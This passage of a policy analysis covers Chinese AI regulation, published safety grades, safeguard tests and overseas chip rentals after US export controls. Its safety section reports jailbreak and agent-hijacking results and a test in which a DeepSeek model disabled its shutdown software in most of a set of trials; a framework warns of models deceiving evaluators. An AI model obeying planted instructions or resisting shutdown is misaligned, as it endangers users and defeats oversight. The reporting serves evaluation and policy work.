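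These duties begin when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop models without offering such a service, so training a very capable model does not by itself trigger the duties. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reached a similar view of Chinese law as a whole. Its review, summarised in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, found that the binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess a model's risks according to its capability.

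Chinese officials recognise those risks. A national standards committee, working under the country's internet regulator, published a new version of its AI safety governance framework on 14 September 2026. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) (the title refers to a disclosure gap in Chinese safety testing) reports that the committee warns that models may acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators and hide what they can do. The committee also insists that people keep AI under control. These concerns would be familiar to Western safety researchers. But according to SemiAnalysis, the framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability.

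Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train must normally evaluate it for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement that guarantees public disclosure, as Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

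The European duties apply to a developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. A Chinese company that sells in Germany must comply with them whether its chips are in Johor or Inner Mongolia.

#### Where Chinese rules are stricter

Someone worried about fraud or fake video could reasonably consider China more constrained than the United States. American companies have no general federal duty to label what their models generate or to file an algorithm before launch. Since 2025, China has also required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. Colville compares this with the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed several incidents involving their AI agents despite weak legal oversight.

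China's rules require reporting to the state, however, and the public may hear nothing. Z.ai, a Beijing developer, used to publish a list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model. It has since taken the list down and says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. The Chinese government may well know more about Chinese AI incidents than the US government knows about American ones, but foreigners learn less about the Chinese incidents.

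Chinese content rules also have much less effect once a model leaves the country. CTGT, a San Francisco company, used distillation to train a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to China, but the new model answered at least one of them, on the detention of Uyghurs, very differently (Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). CTGT sells customised models, so it gains if customers stop worrying about censorship. The finding is good news for people who fear Chinese censorship, but it also suggests that a constraint Beijing put into a model may not survive in what foreign users build from it.

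### What Chinese developers test and publish

The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Developer | Home | Overall grade (score) | Current harms | Risk assessment |
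|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C (2.01) | C | C+ |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | C- | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F |

The three Chinese developers average 0.74, against 1.78 for the five that the institute counts as American. But nationality is a poor predictor of an individual developer's grade. Alibaba is rated slightly better than xAI, and the company with the worst score is subject to the European Union's comparatively strict law.

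Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta on "Current harms", which covers matters such as harmful outputs, privacy and watermarking. All three Chinese developers failed "Risk assessment", which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. This roughly matches Chinese law, which regulates outputs but not capabilities. The institute thinks that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation.

The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The institute supplemented public documents with a survey, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer it. A company that tests carefully in private would still get a poor grade.

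SemiAnalysis looked for a specific safety result for each of 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found one for 31 models, or 3.6 percent, and for only nine of these had the company published the result by launch day. The method lowers the figure. If a developer tested its main model and released it in seven other sizes without separate results, SemiAnalysis would count one disclosure in eight. It gave no comparable figure for American developers, and it warned that finding no result does not prove that nobody ran a test.

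It also found that, however one counts, no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests of its risks in all three areas of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their main launches.

### How well the models' safeguards hold up

The most quoted numbers come from 2025 and are now old. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get round a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which someone plants malicious instructions in material that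 an AI agent reads. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model followed those instructions 12 times as often as those running on leading American models.

The gap is large, but CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, not through DeepSeek's own service (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), so the test left out any filters the company adds online. The results still fairly represent what a foreign business gets when it hosts the model itself. CAISI is also not a neutral party. The Commerce Secretary used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

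Researchers without that interest have found weaknesses in newer versions. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro adversarially on subjects including cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical and biological threats, and called its safeguards brittle.

In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tasks. One gave the model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measured how far it could get in turning each into a working attack. The other simulated a break-in to a company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

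| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities on which the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 (the two best) |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators had switched off the American companies' safeguards to measure full capability, so the table compares the models' skill, not their safeguards. The public versions of the American models have safeguards switched on, but the assessment does not show whether these would have stopped the same work.

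The test network also had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. Even so, someone who wants help with an attack may prefer a weaker model that cooperates to a stronger one that refuses. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without going through the company (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). The British institute warned that defenders have a "short window" before today's best cyber capabilities become available without the same safeguards (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

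One of the more careful tests has since come from Fangcun AI, a Chinese group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. It ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through 34 evaluations in October 2026, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model did better than earlier V4 versions on several, including one on blackmail. When warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, but in only 2 percent when the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun took no money or free computing from DeepSeek, and cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The results include no American model, but they show that Chinese safeguards are improving and that outsiders in Beijing can publish unflattering findings about a national champion.

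Together, the tests make it likely that a typical Chinese model refuses misuse requests less often than a leading American one. The size of the difference is unclear because the only direct quantitative comparison of safeguards involves models their makers replaced long ago.

### What changes when a customer moves

Different kinds of move change different constraints.

| Move | Company renting out the chips | Law at the data centre | Developer of the model |
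|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer leaves a Malaysian neocloud for a cloud in China | Changes | Changes | Same |
| A Thai start-up leaves an American cloud for a Chinese one in Thailand | Changes | Same | Same |
| A European bank replaces an American model with a downloaded Chinese one | May stay the same | May stay the same | Changes |

The November rule targets the Chinese developer in the top row. If that developer moves from Johor to Inner Mongolia, it will keep the same engineers, test procedures and home law, so it has no obvious reason to start or stop checking its models for dangerous biological knowledge. The Malaysian neocloud was not inspecting the model, and Malaysian law did not even require the neocloud to name its customer.

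The move does take away foreign influence over the developer. In November the United States blacklisted Speedmatrix, its parent company Megaspeed and five other companies. Malaysia responded by telling its data centre operators not to host them, lease space to them or serve them (The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*). A cloud in China that runs on Chinese chips would have little reason to comply with such a request. Foreign governments may also see less of what the developer is doing, though American agencies could never obtain a Malaysian company's records as easily as those of an American cloud.

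That influence could matter a great deal in an emergency, for instance if a government wanted to halt a particular training run. So far, the US government has used it to decide who gets compute. It has not made foreign access conditional on safety tests, so a developer that leaves does not escape any such condition.

If a Chinese developer is about as careful in one place as in the other, its k is close to 1, and the targeted customers' part of the formula becomes D(s − 1). Since s cannot exceed 1, that part cannot be positive, so the restriction cannot backfire through these developers, though it may achieve nothing if they replace everything they lose. A critic who thinks it does backfire has to either put a high value on the lost influence or base the case on the restriction's effect on bystanders.

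A bystander that changes only its cloud provider, such as the Thai start-up, also seems to lose few safety constraints. It keeps the same model with the same refusals, and its American provider was probably not monitoring its work. Its data may be more exposed to the Chinese state, which is a serious problem for the start-up but a separate issue from AI safety.

The European bank gives up more safeguards. When it used a closed American model, the developer filtered what passed between the bank's staff and the model, and could detect abuse and close an account. Now that the bank runs Kimi K3 on its own servers, it has only the refusals Moonshot trained into the weights and any safeguards it adds itself. The most immediate danger is to the bank. If the hijacking results from 2025 still hold even in part, an agent that reads customers' emails would be more likely to obey an instruction that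 a thief had hidden in one of them.

The bank would not have written malware, however, and people who want to write it can download Kimi K3 whether or not the bank keeps its contract. A high k for bystanders therefore applies to compute that was being used mostly for harmless work. It raises the risk of accidents and theft more than the risk of deliberate attack, unless the new customers' money and attention help Chinese developers build stronger models with the same weak safeguards.

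## Did Chinese developers move to overseas data centres when chip exports were barred?

Chinese developers have had a strong reason to rent chips abroad since October 2022, when the United States stopped them from buying the best ones, and many have done so. Recent estimates mostly put the compute they rent at 1 million to 1.2 million H100-equivalents (each is the processing power of one Nvidia H100). The share of China's compute this represents is less certain, as is how much Chinese companies would have rented without the restrictions.

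### The documented rentals

Two early contracts became public in late 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after the H100's, and American rules bar Chinese companies from buying it. In December the Financial Times described a $1.2 billion contract, or $80,000 per chip, that gave the Chinese internet company Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips in Japan. A B200 has about 2.3 times the processing power of an H100, so Tencent's chips equal about 34,000 H100s, and INF Tech's equal about 5,200 if they are also B200s.

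The deals of 2026 were much larger. Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance and Alibaba sought similar long-term leases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026), which draws largely on the Financial Times. The article also reports that most of these overseas data centres run chips like Nvidia's B300. The Oracle lease amounted to between 230,000 and 340,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whether Tencent's chips were B200s or B300s, which is at least six times the Japanese contract.

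ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is probably the largest tenant. It is reportedly Oracle's biggest customer, although that ranking doesn't show how many chips it rents. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, earns 69 percent of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, takes this to be ByteDance in its November 2026 analysis of the rental market. Fifteen Chinese banks have also pledged $18.9 billion towards a ByteDance loan, reportedly for building data centres in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero puts their share at 64 percent, which implies a loan of nearly $30 billion.

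ByteDance and Alibaba also tried to buy chips for their own sites outside China. The House of Representatives disclosed on 19 November that the two companies had applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk points out that the chips would have added roughly as much computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, as Chinese companies already rent abroad.

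Smaller developers also rent data centre capacity overseas. The White House said that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, had used Blackwell chips at a facility in Thailand. Moonshot then held talks about clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia chips in Europe.

ChinaTalk calculates that three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the traceable overseas compute at sites linked to Chinese tenants, using data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large data centres. DayOne runs two of the Johor sites, and Bridge Data Centres, backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital, runs the third. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. Between January and October 2026, the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

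### Four estimates of the rented total

The published estimates of China's rented compute come mainly from people who want tighter controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put it in October 2026 at about 1.0 million of China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and expected it to reach 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. The totals include Chinese-made chips, lawful imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud compute. The institute urged American policymakers to restrict China's access to foreign clouds. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reported these figures, citing the South China Morning Post.

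It forecasts that without the November rule, rentals would have supplied 1.8 million of the 4.2 million units that China gained in a year to 2027. American-designed chips would have made up about 65 percent of the 2027 total of 5.7 million units. If all the rented chips were American-designed, about half of China's American-designed compute would have been outside the country.

Before the rule came out, SemiAnalysis expected the largest Chinese cloud companies to double their overseas leasing by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts of power. Gigawatts can't be converted directly to H100-equivalents, because each new generation of chips does more work per watt. A count of the largest cloud companies would also leave out smaller developers such as Moonshot. Even with these differences, the forecast is hard to reconcile with a near-tripling in about a year.

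ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that remote access supplied more than a third of all Chinese compute. In November, using a new model, it lowered its estimate to about a fifth of the total, but a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. It puts the rented amount at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and calls its numbers illustrative.

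Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) gives a less certain answer. King notes that large American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022. Allowing for what American AI developers rent, King concludes that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million. The upper figure is nearly twice what the Institute for Progress thinks China has from all sources, so it is an upper bound rather than a realistic estimate.

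| Estimate | Rented compute (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | About 1 million | 2.8 million | More than a third |
| King, May 2026 | 0.67 to 9 million | No estimate | No estimate |
| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | 1.0 million | 4.6 million | 22 percent |
| Institute for Progress, for 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32 percent |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million | About 6 million (implied) | About a fifth |

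(Garcia Herrero quotes the institute's share for 2026 as 23 percent. Rounding could account for the difference.)

### Why the shares differ

ChinaTalk's figure for the share of China's compute rented overseas fell from a third to a fifth because the estimated total grew, while the rented amount rose slightly. If 1.2 million is a fifth of China's compute, the total is about 6 million, more than double the April figure. China did acquire chips in those seven months, but a good part of the increase probably comes from the new model.

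Estimates like the April total involve a lot of guesswork. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) adds up chips by source. It has good data on lawful purchases from American companies, about 460,000 H100-equivalents, because the sellers publish accounts. It estimates smuggled chips by simulation, and it names remote access as one of its two largest uncertainties. Its 90 percent range for the total is 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

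A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* demand-side analysis, starts from the work that the chips do. It estimates that serving Chinese AI users keeps about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy at any moment. Deployed chips are idle for part of the time, so it divides by 55 percent and gets 431,000. It then adds 128,000 for training, which makes about 558,000, and assumes that only 20 percent of all the chips in China's fleet are operating at once:

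558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The two authors worked separately and reached nearly the same answer, but the second author admits that the agreement could easily be luck. That author considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible for the last step, which would put the total anywhere from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. With errors this large, we can't find the rented amount by subtracting the chips inside China from the total that Chinese companies need.

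The April figure for rented compute may also have been too high. If Chinese companies rented 1.2 million units in November, and sites in Johor and Batam had added 700,000 since January, the companies started the year with only about 500,000. An estimate of 1 million in April is hard to reconcile with those figures, unless much of the new capacity was still empty or had other tenants.

The rented share also depends on the unit used to count chips. An H100-equivalent measures a chip's peak arithmetic performance but not its memory, which often limits how fast a chip can serve users. Nvidia's H20, designed for China to comply with the 2023 controls, has about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of an H200 but high memory bandwidth. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference.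 A count based on inference performance would therefore make China's own stock look larger and the rented share smaller.

Rented compute makes up a larger share of the compute suitable for training leading models, which takes thousands of chips working together. ChinaTalk's calculations for frontier training count only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, a size that INF Tech's would barely reach. On its November figures, about 2.4 million of the 4.8 million units of compute in China qualify, as does nearly all the rented compute. The rented share is therefore better put at a third for the developers whom the United States most wants to slow down, and at a fifth for China's AI industry as a whole.

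Chinese companies also get smuggled chips, which are counted separately in these estimates. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000.

### The Chinese share of Southeast Asian data centres

Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, estimates that 32 percent of data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia serves China, based on owners and tenants whose identities are known. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63 percent. In Malaysia and Thailand, more than 45 percent of capacity has links to China.

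These percentages are weak evidence about AI chips. A data centre's capacity includes ordinary servers that store photographs or run banking software, and Garcia Herrero counts links through ownership as well as tenancy. A Chinese-owned building full of Malaysian government servers could therefore count as China-linked.

If both figures refer to the same capacity, nobody outside the industry knows who uses 31 percent of it. China-linked capacity makes up 32 points of the remaining 69, or 46 percent. If the unknown part had the same share, it would add about 14 points, but there is no way to check. Unnamed customers may have more to hide than named ones, or they may be ordinary businesses such as banks.

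The way the region builds data centres also makes it harder to tell who uses them. Only 16 percent of capacity there belongs to companies that built it for themselves, compared with 48 percent in the United States. The rest of the region's capacity is co-location space, whose owners may not know the final user.

Even a complete list of tenants would not show what matters most, which is whether a tenant was training a model or serving users, how many of its chips were running, and whether it was passing capacity on to another company. The cloud providers know some of this, but as far as King is aware, they do not share the figure for Chinese use with the public or the US government. ChinaTalk argues that the US government needs to see how the providers operate even if it does not want to obstruct them, because otherwise it cannot tell whether its controls work.

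### Did the controls cause the move?

Chinese companies might have rented more compute abroad even without export controls. Demand for AI chips grew everywhere in these years, and American developers rented far more than Chinese ones. A rise in the number of chips Chinese companies rented is therefore weak evidence by itself that the controls pushed them overseas.

Some of the compute also serves people outside China. A data centre close to its users responds faster, and TikTok's users are all abroad. Moonshot wanted European clusters mainly for inference, though it also asked about training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* (2026). But a company can serve foreign users without renting abroad, as DeepSeek does for its many users in other countries from hardware in China. Ranking videos also doesn't seem to need chips on this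 scale. The recommendation systems of the big Chinese apps keep about 30,000 H100-equivalents busy, according to a guess in ChinaTalk's demand-side article. That is a small number beside 1.2 million, even if many more chips are kept for peak hours.

Cheaper electricity can explain even less. If we assume that a chip and its cooling draw 2 kilowatts all year, or 17,520 kilowatt-hours, and that power costs 5 cents less per kilowatt-hour in Johor than in China, the saving is $876 a year. Tencent's Japanese contract came to $80,000 per chip, so the electricity saving alone would not justify moving a cluster abroad.

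Prices inside China are much clearer evidence of scarcity. A rack of B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million there in 2026, nearly five times as much. Part of the difference goes to smugglers for the risk they take. The rest is a premium that buyers pay to have the chips in China, and they probably wouldn't pay it if they preferred to use data centres in Malaysia.

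Chinese tenants' demand for Blackwell chips, which they could not lawfully buy, also suggests that export controls influenced their move overseas. A company that only wanted to be near its users or save on power could have used chips it could lawfully buy. According to ChinaTalk, an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of Blackwell use. The developers could have got these chips only by renting or smuggling them, and the analysis cannot establish which.

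The timing fits only loosely, since the big increase at the Johor sites came more than three years after the first controls. In the meantime, Nvidia kept designing chips that narrowly complied with the rules. Chinese companies could buy its A800 and H800 until October 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, which made renting less urgent. By November 2026, they were renting more than twice as much compute as they had lawfully bought from American companies since 2020.

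American export controls were no longer the only obstacle by then. Since January 2026 the United States has considered licences for H200 sales to China, but Beijing has blocked those chips at the border to protect its own chip makers. Nvidia also cut its list of authorised buyers in Asia by more than half, which Tom's Hardware reports pushed more Chinese companies towards leasing. A Chinese developer that rented H200s in Malaysia in the summer of 2026 was getting round Chinese policy as much as American policy. The American ban remains the main reason Chinese developers rent Blackwells overseas.

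Together, these findings are strong evidence that Chinese developers rented chips to replace some of those they could not buy. The substitution rate, s in the earlier model, is unknown because nobody knows how many chips these companies would have bought in an open market, but it was probably well below 1. ByteDance and Alibaba would not have applied for another 1.12 million H200s if renting had met their needs, and the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States still has about a 16-fold lead over China in training compute.

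### Whose clouds they moved to

Chinese developers moved to data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Japan, where they used Nvidia chips. Some of the companies they rented from were American, including Oracle, and American private equity firms own four of the ten largest data centre operators in Southeast Asia. Because Nvidia still sold the chips, the American chip industry lost much less than it would have if the developers had gone to Huawei. This is the best-documented case of displacement by chip controls, and it provides little support for the fear that restrictions drive customers out of American reach.

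The relative risk, k, is probably close to 1 for developers that move in this way, so the displacement weakened the controls but did not make them backfire.

American influence over these tenants had practical effects. Oracle cancelled Tencent's lease of 100,000 chips in early November, after US officials had expressed concern and before the new rule took effect. Nvidia's cap on Chinese business applies to its cloud partners worldwide, and its sales teams communicated it verbally. The cap covers new leases but not existing ones. Nvidia now also requires providers in Southeast Asia that want to become its partners to install software that tracks their chips.

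But influence works only on tenants that someone has identified. Megaspeed, which the United States blacklisted in November, had reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. At one point it was due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia from Bridge. American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation, but the chips had left the United States long before. Large overseas rentals may have been within American reach for years while officials knew very little about them.

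Early reports suggest that Chinese developers had come to depend on overseas data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Southeast Asia had more compute than it could rent out after the November rule. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, was already late with its GLM-5.5 model, and one source told Reuters that the new restrictions could push the release into 2027. Lin reports that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, the company's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. Both companies may have other reasons to blame American rules for a delay, and American developers' attempts to stop them from training on American models' outputs are also slowing them down. But if a Chinese cloud were ready to take over the work on equal terms, losing a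 lease in Malaysia should not delay Moonshot's releases by half a year.

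## Can Chinese chips and clouds replace the lost compute?

Chinese chips can replace only a small part of the rented compute in the next year or two, because Chinese manufacturers already have more orders for AI chips than they can fill. A developer that loses access to Nvidia chips in Malaysia and rents Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia is mostly taking them from another Chinese customer. One company may replace nearly all its lost compute this way, even though China as a whole replaces very little. How long the shortage lasts depends on how fast China can expand production, and on whether American controls speed up that expansion.

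### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips, accounts for about 80 percent of the AI compute that Chinese chip makers produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Measured this way, Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, it is 6 percent.

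Nvidia's output is a good benchmark for the race between the two countries, but a less useful one for measuring displacement. Chinese developers stand to lose the roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents they rent abroad, and Huawei makes nearly three quarters of that amount in a year. That would be a serious substitute if the chips had no other buyers and Huawei could keep making them at this rate. It is doubtful that Huawei can, because of where the memory comes from.

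| Chip | Units in 2026 (Epoch AI's median) | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. If the memory is too slow, the processor spends much of its time waiting. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Huawei gave its Ascend 950PR chip slower memory and designed it for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, because that stage needs less bandwidth. Only half of this year's Ascend chips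 have HBM, and Chinese factories supply it for about a third of those.

Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. The 4 percent figure includes chips with foreign or slower memory, so the lower estimate does not mean Huawei's share would fall. Its share from chips with Chinese HBM alone would double from about 0.5 percent in 2026 to about 1 percent in 2028. Output of these chips would rise from about 120,000 H100-equivalents a year to nearly 1 million, not counting any chips with slower memory.

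That is fast growth, but the Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies to be renting 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Huawei's entire 2028 output of HBM chips would replace about a third of that, even if all of it went to those companies.

### Why each chip does less

Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects a twofold gap to persist through 2030.

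Making each piece of silicon larger is one way to compensate, but a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. The share of pieces that work falls exponentially with their area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip of which 70 percent work. With the same density of defects, an 800 mm² piece would work only 12 percent of the time:

0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.12

Huawei has instead moved to smaller pieces of silicon. The 910C has two pieces of about 665 mm² each, and the 950 has two of about 400 mm². Under the phone example's assumptions, that change would raise the share of pieces that work from 18 to 35 percent. Huawei probably gave up some performance to get more usable chips.

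Garcia Herrero puts Huawei's 950DT and the Siyuan 590, from the smaller Chinese designer Cambricon, at about 55 to 75 percent below the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI rates the 950DT slightly higher, at about half an H100 in arithmetic, with similar memory bandwidth. Nvidia's current B300 does nearly seven times as much low-precision arithmetic as the 950DT, and Epoch AI expects the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

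Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascends, compared with 72 chips in an Nvidia rack. According to an analyst at Hutong Research quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, the system can rival Nvidia's GB200 rack on some measures but costs $8 million, too much for smaller developers. Larger clusters also use more of the already scarce chips, so they help the developers that get them without increasing China's total compute.

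Because of software, the practical gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips is larger than their specifications suggest. Developers have spent years writing and debugging programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and far less time on Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, after officials encouraged it to use them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still had to go back to Nvidia chips.

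Huawei promised that year to make CANN open source by the end of December, which would let outside developers fix problems themselves. DeepSeek's later results look better, although "trained on Huawei" can mean several things. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training of V4, its April 2026 model, but Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei did not specify which stage. The stage matters because pretraining, in which a model learns from trillions of words, takes far more compute than the fine-tuning that follows. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, in Hindustan Times, cites people who told the Wall Street Journal that DeepSeek is now training its next flagship, V5, on Ascends. If V5 performs well and was pretrained mainly on those chips, one of the stronger reasons to doubt Huawei as a substitute will disappear.

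#### Huawei's next chips

Huawei said in September 2026 that it would release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 instead of at the end of that year (dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026)). According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the 960PR will follow in the third quarter, the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, with performance roughly doubling each generation.

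Launching the Ascend 960DT earlier doesn't increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 960DT will have 288 gigabytes, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), while Epoch AI assumes 96 for the 950DTs that ship this year. The Chinese HBM that goes into 240,000 of the older chips would fill only 80,000 of the new ones. If each has twice the processing power of an old chip, they would match 160,000 old ones, so the same memory would yield a third less compute. China's HBM output is growing quickly enough to outweigh this, and Huawei could sell versions with less memory. Still, the launch date is weak evidence of how much compute Chinese developers will get in 2027.

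### Whether Chinese clouds have room

Chinese clouds were already short of capacity before the November rule. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions shortly after releasing Kimi K3 in July, and apologised in October for limiting how much customers could use an updated version. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has restricted the length of documents its chatbot will read, because it needs the chips for training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that shortages had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year.

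New chips are slow to arrive. SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity and DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest chips, according to Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, which is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has raised the chip's price by 60 percent, citing a shortage of components.

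Huawei has a data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and other data to estimate that it holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. Chinese companies would need about 15 data centres of its present size to replace the compute they rent abroad.

The shortage will hurt some developers much more than others. Ho expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to do best because they invested early in domestic data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent compute from these rivals. Companies that build applications on existing models are unlikely to suffer much. The founder of a Chinese education company said in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that very few of these companies train their own models, and that those that do don't need the best hardware.

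One quick way for Chinese companies to adapt is to move inference to Huawei's Ascend chips, which handle it better than training, and keep their Nvidia chips for training new models. However, they can do this only as fast as Huawei delivers the chips, and many already run inference on Chinese chips.

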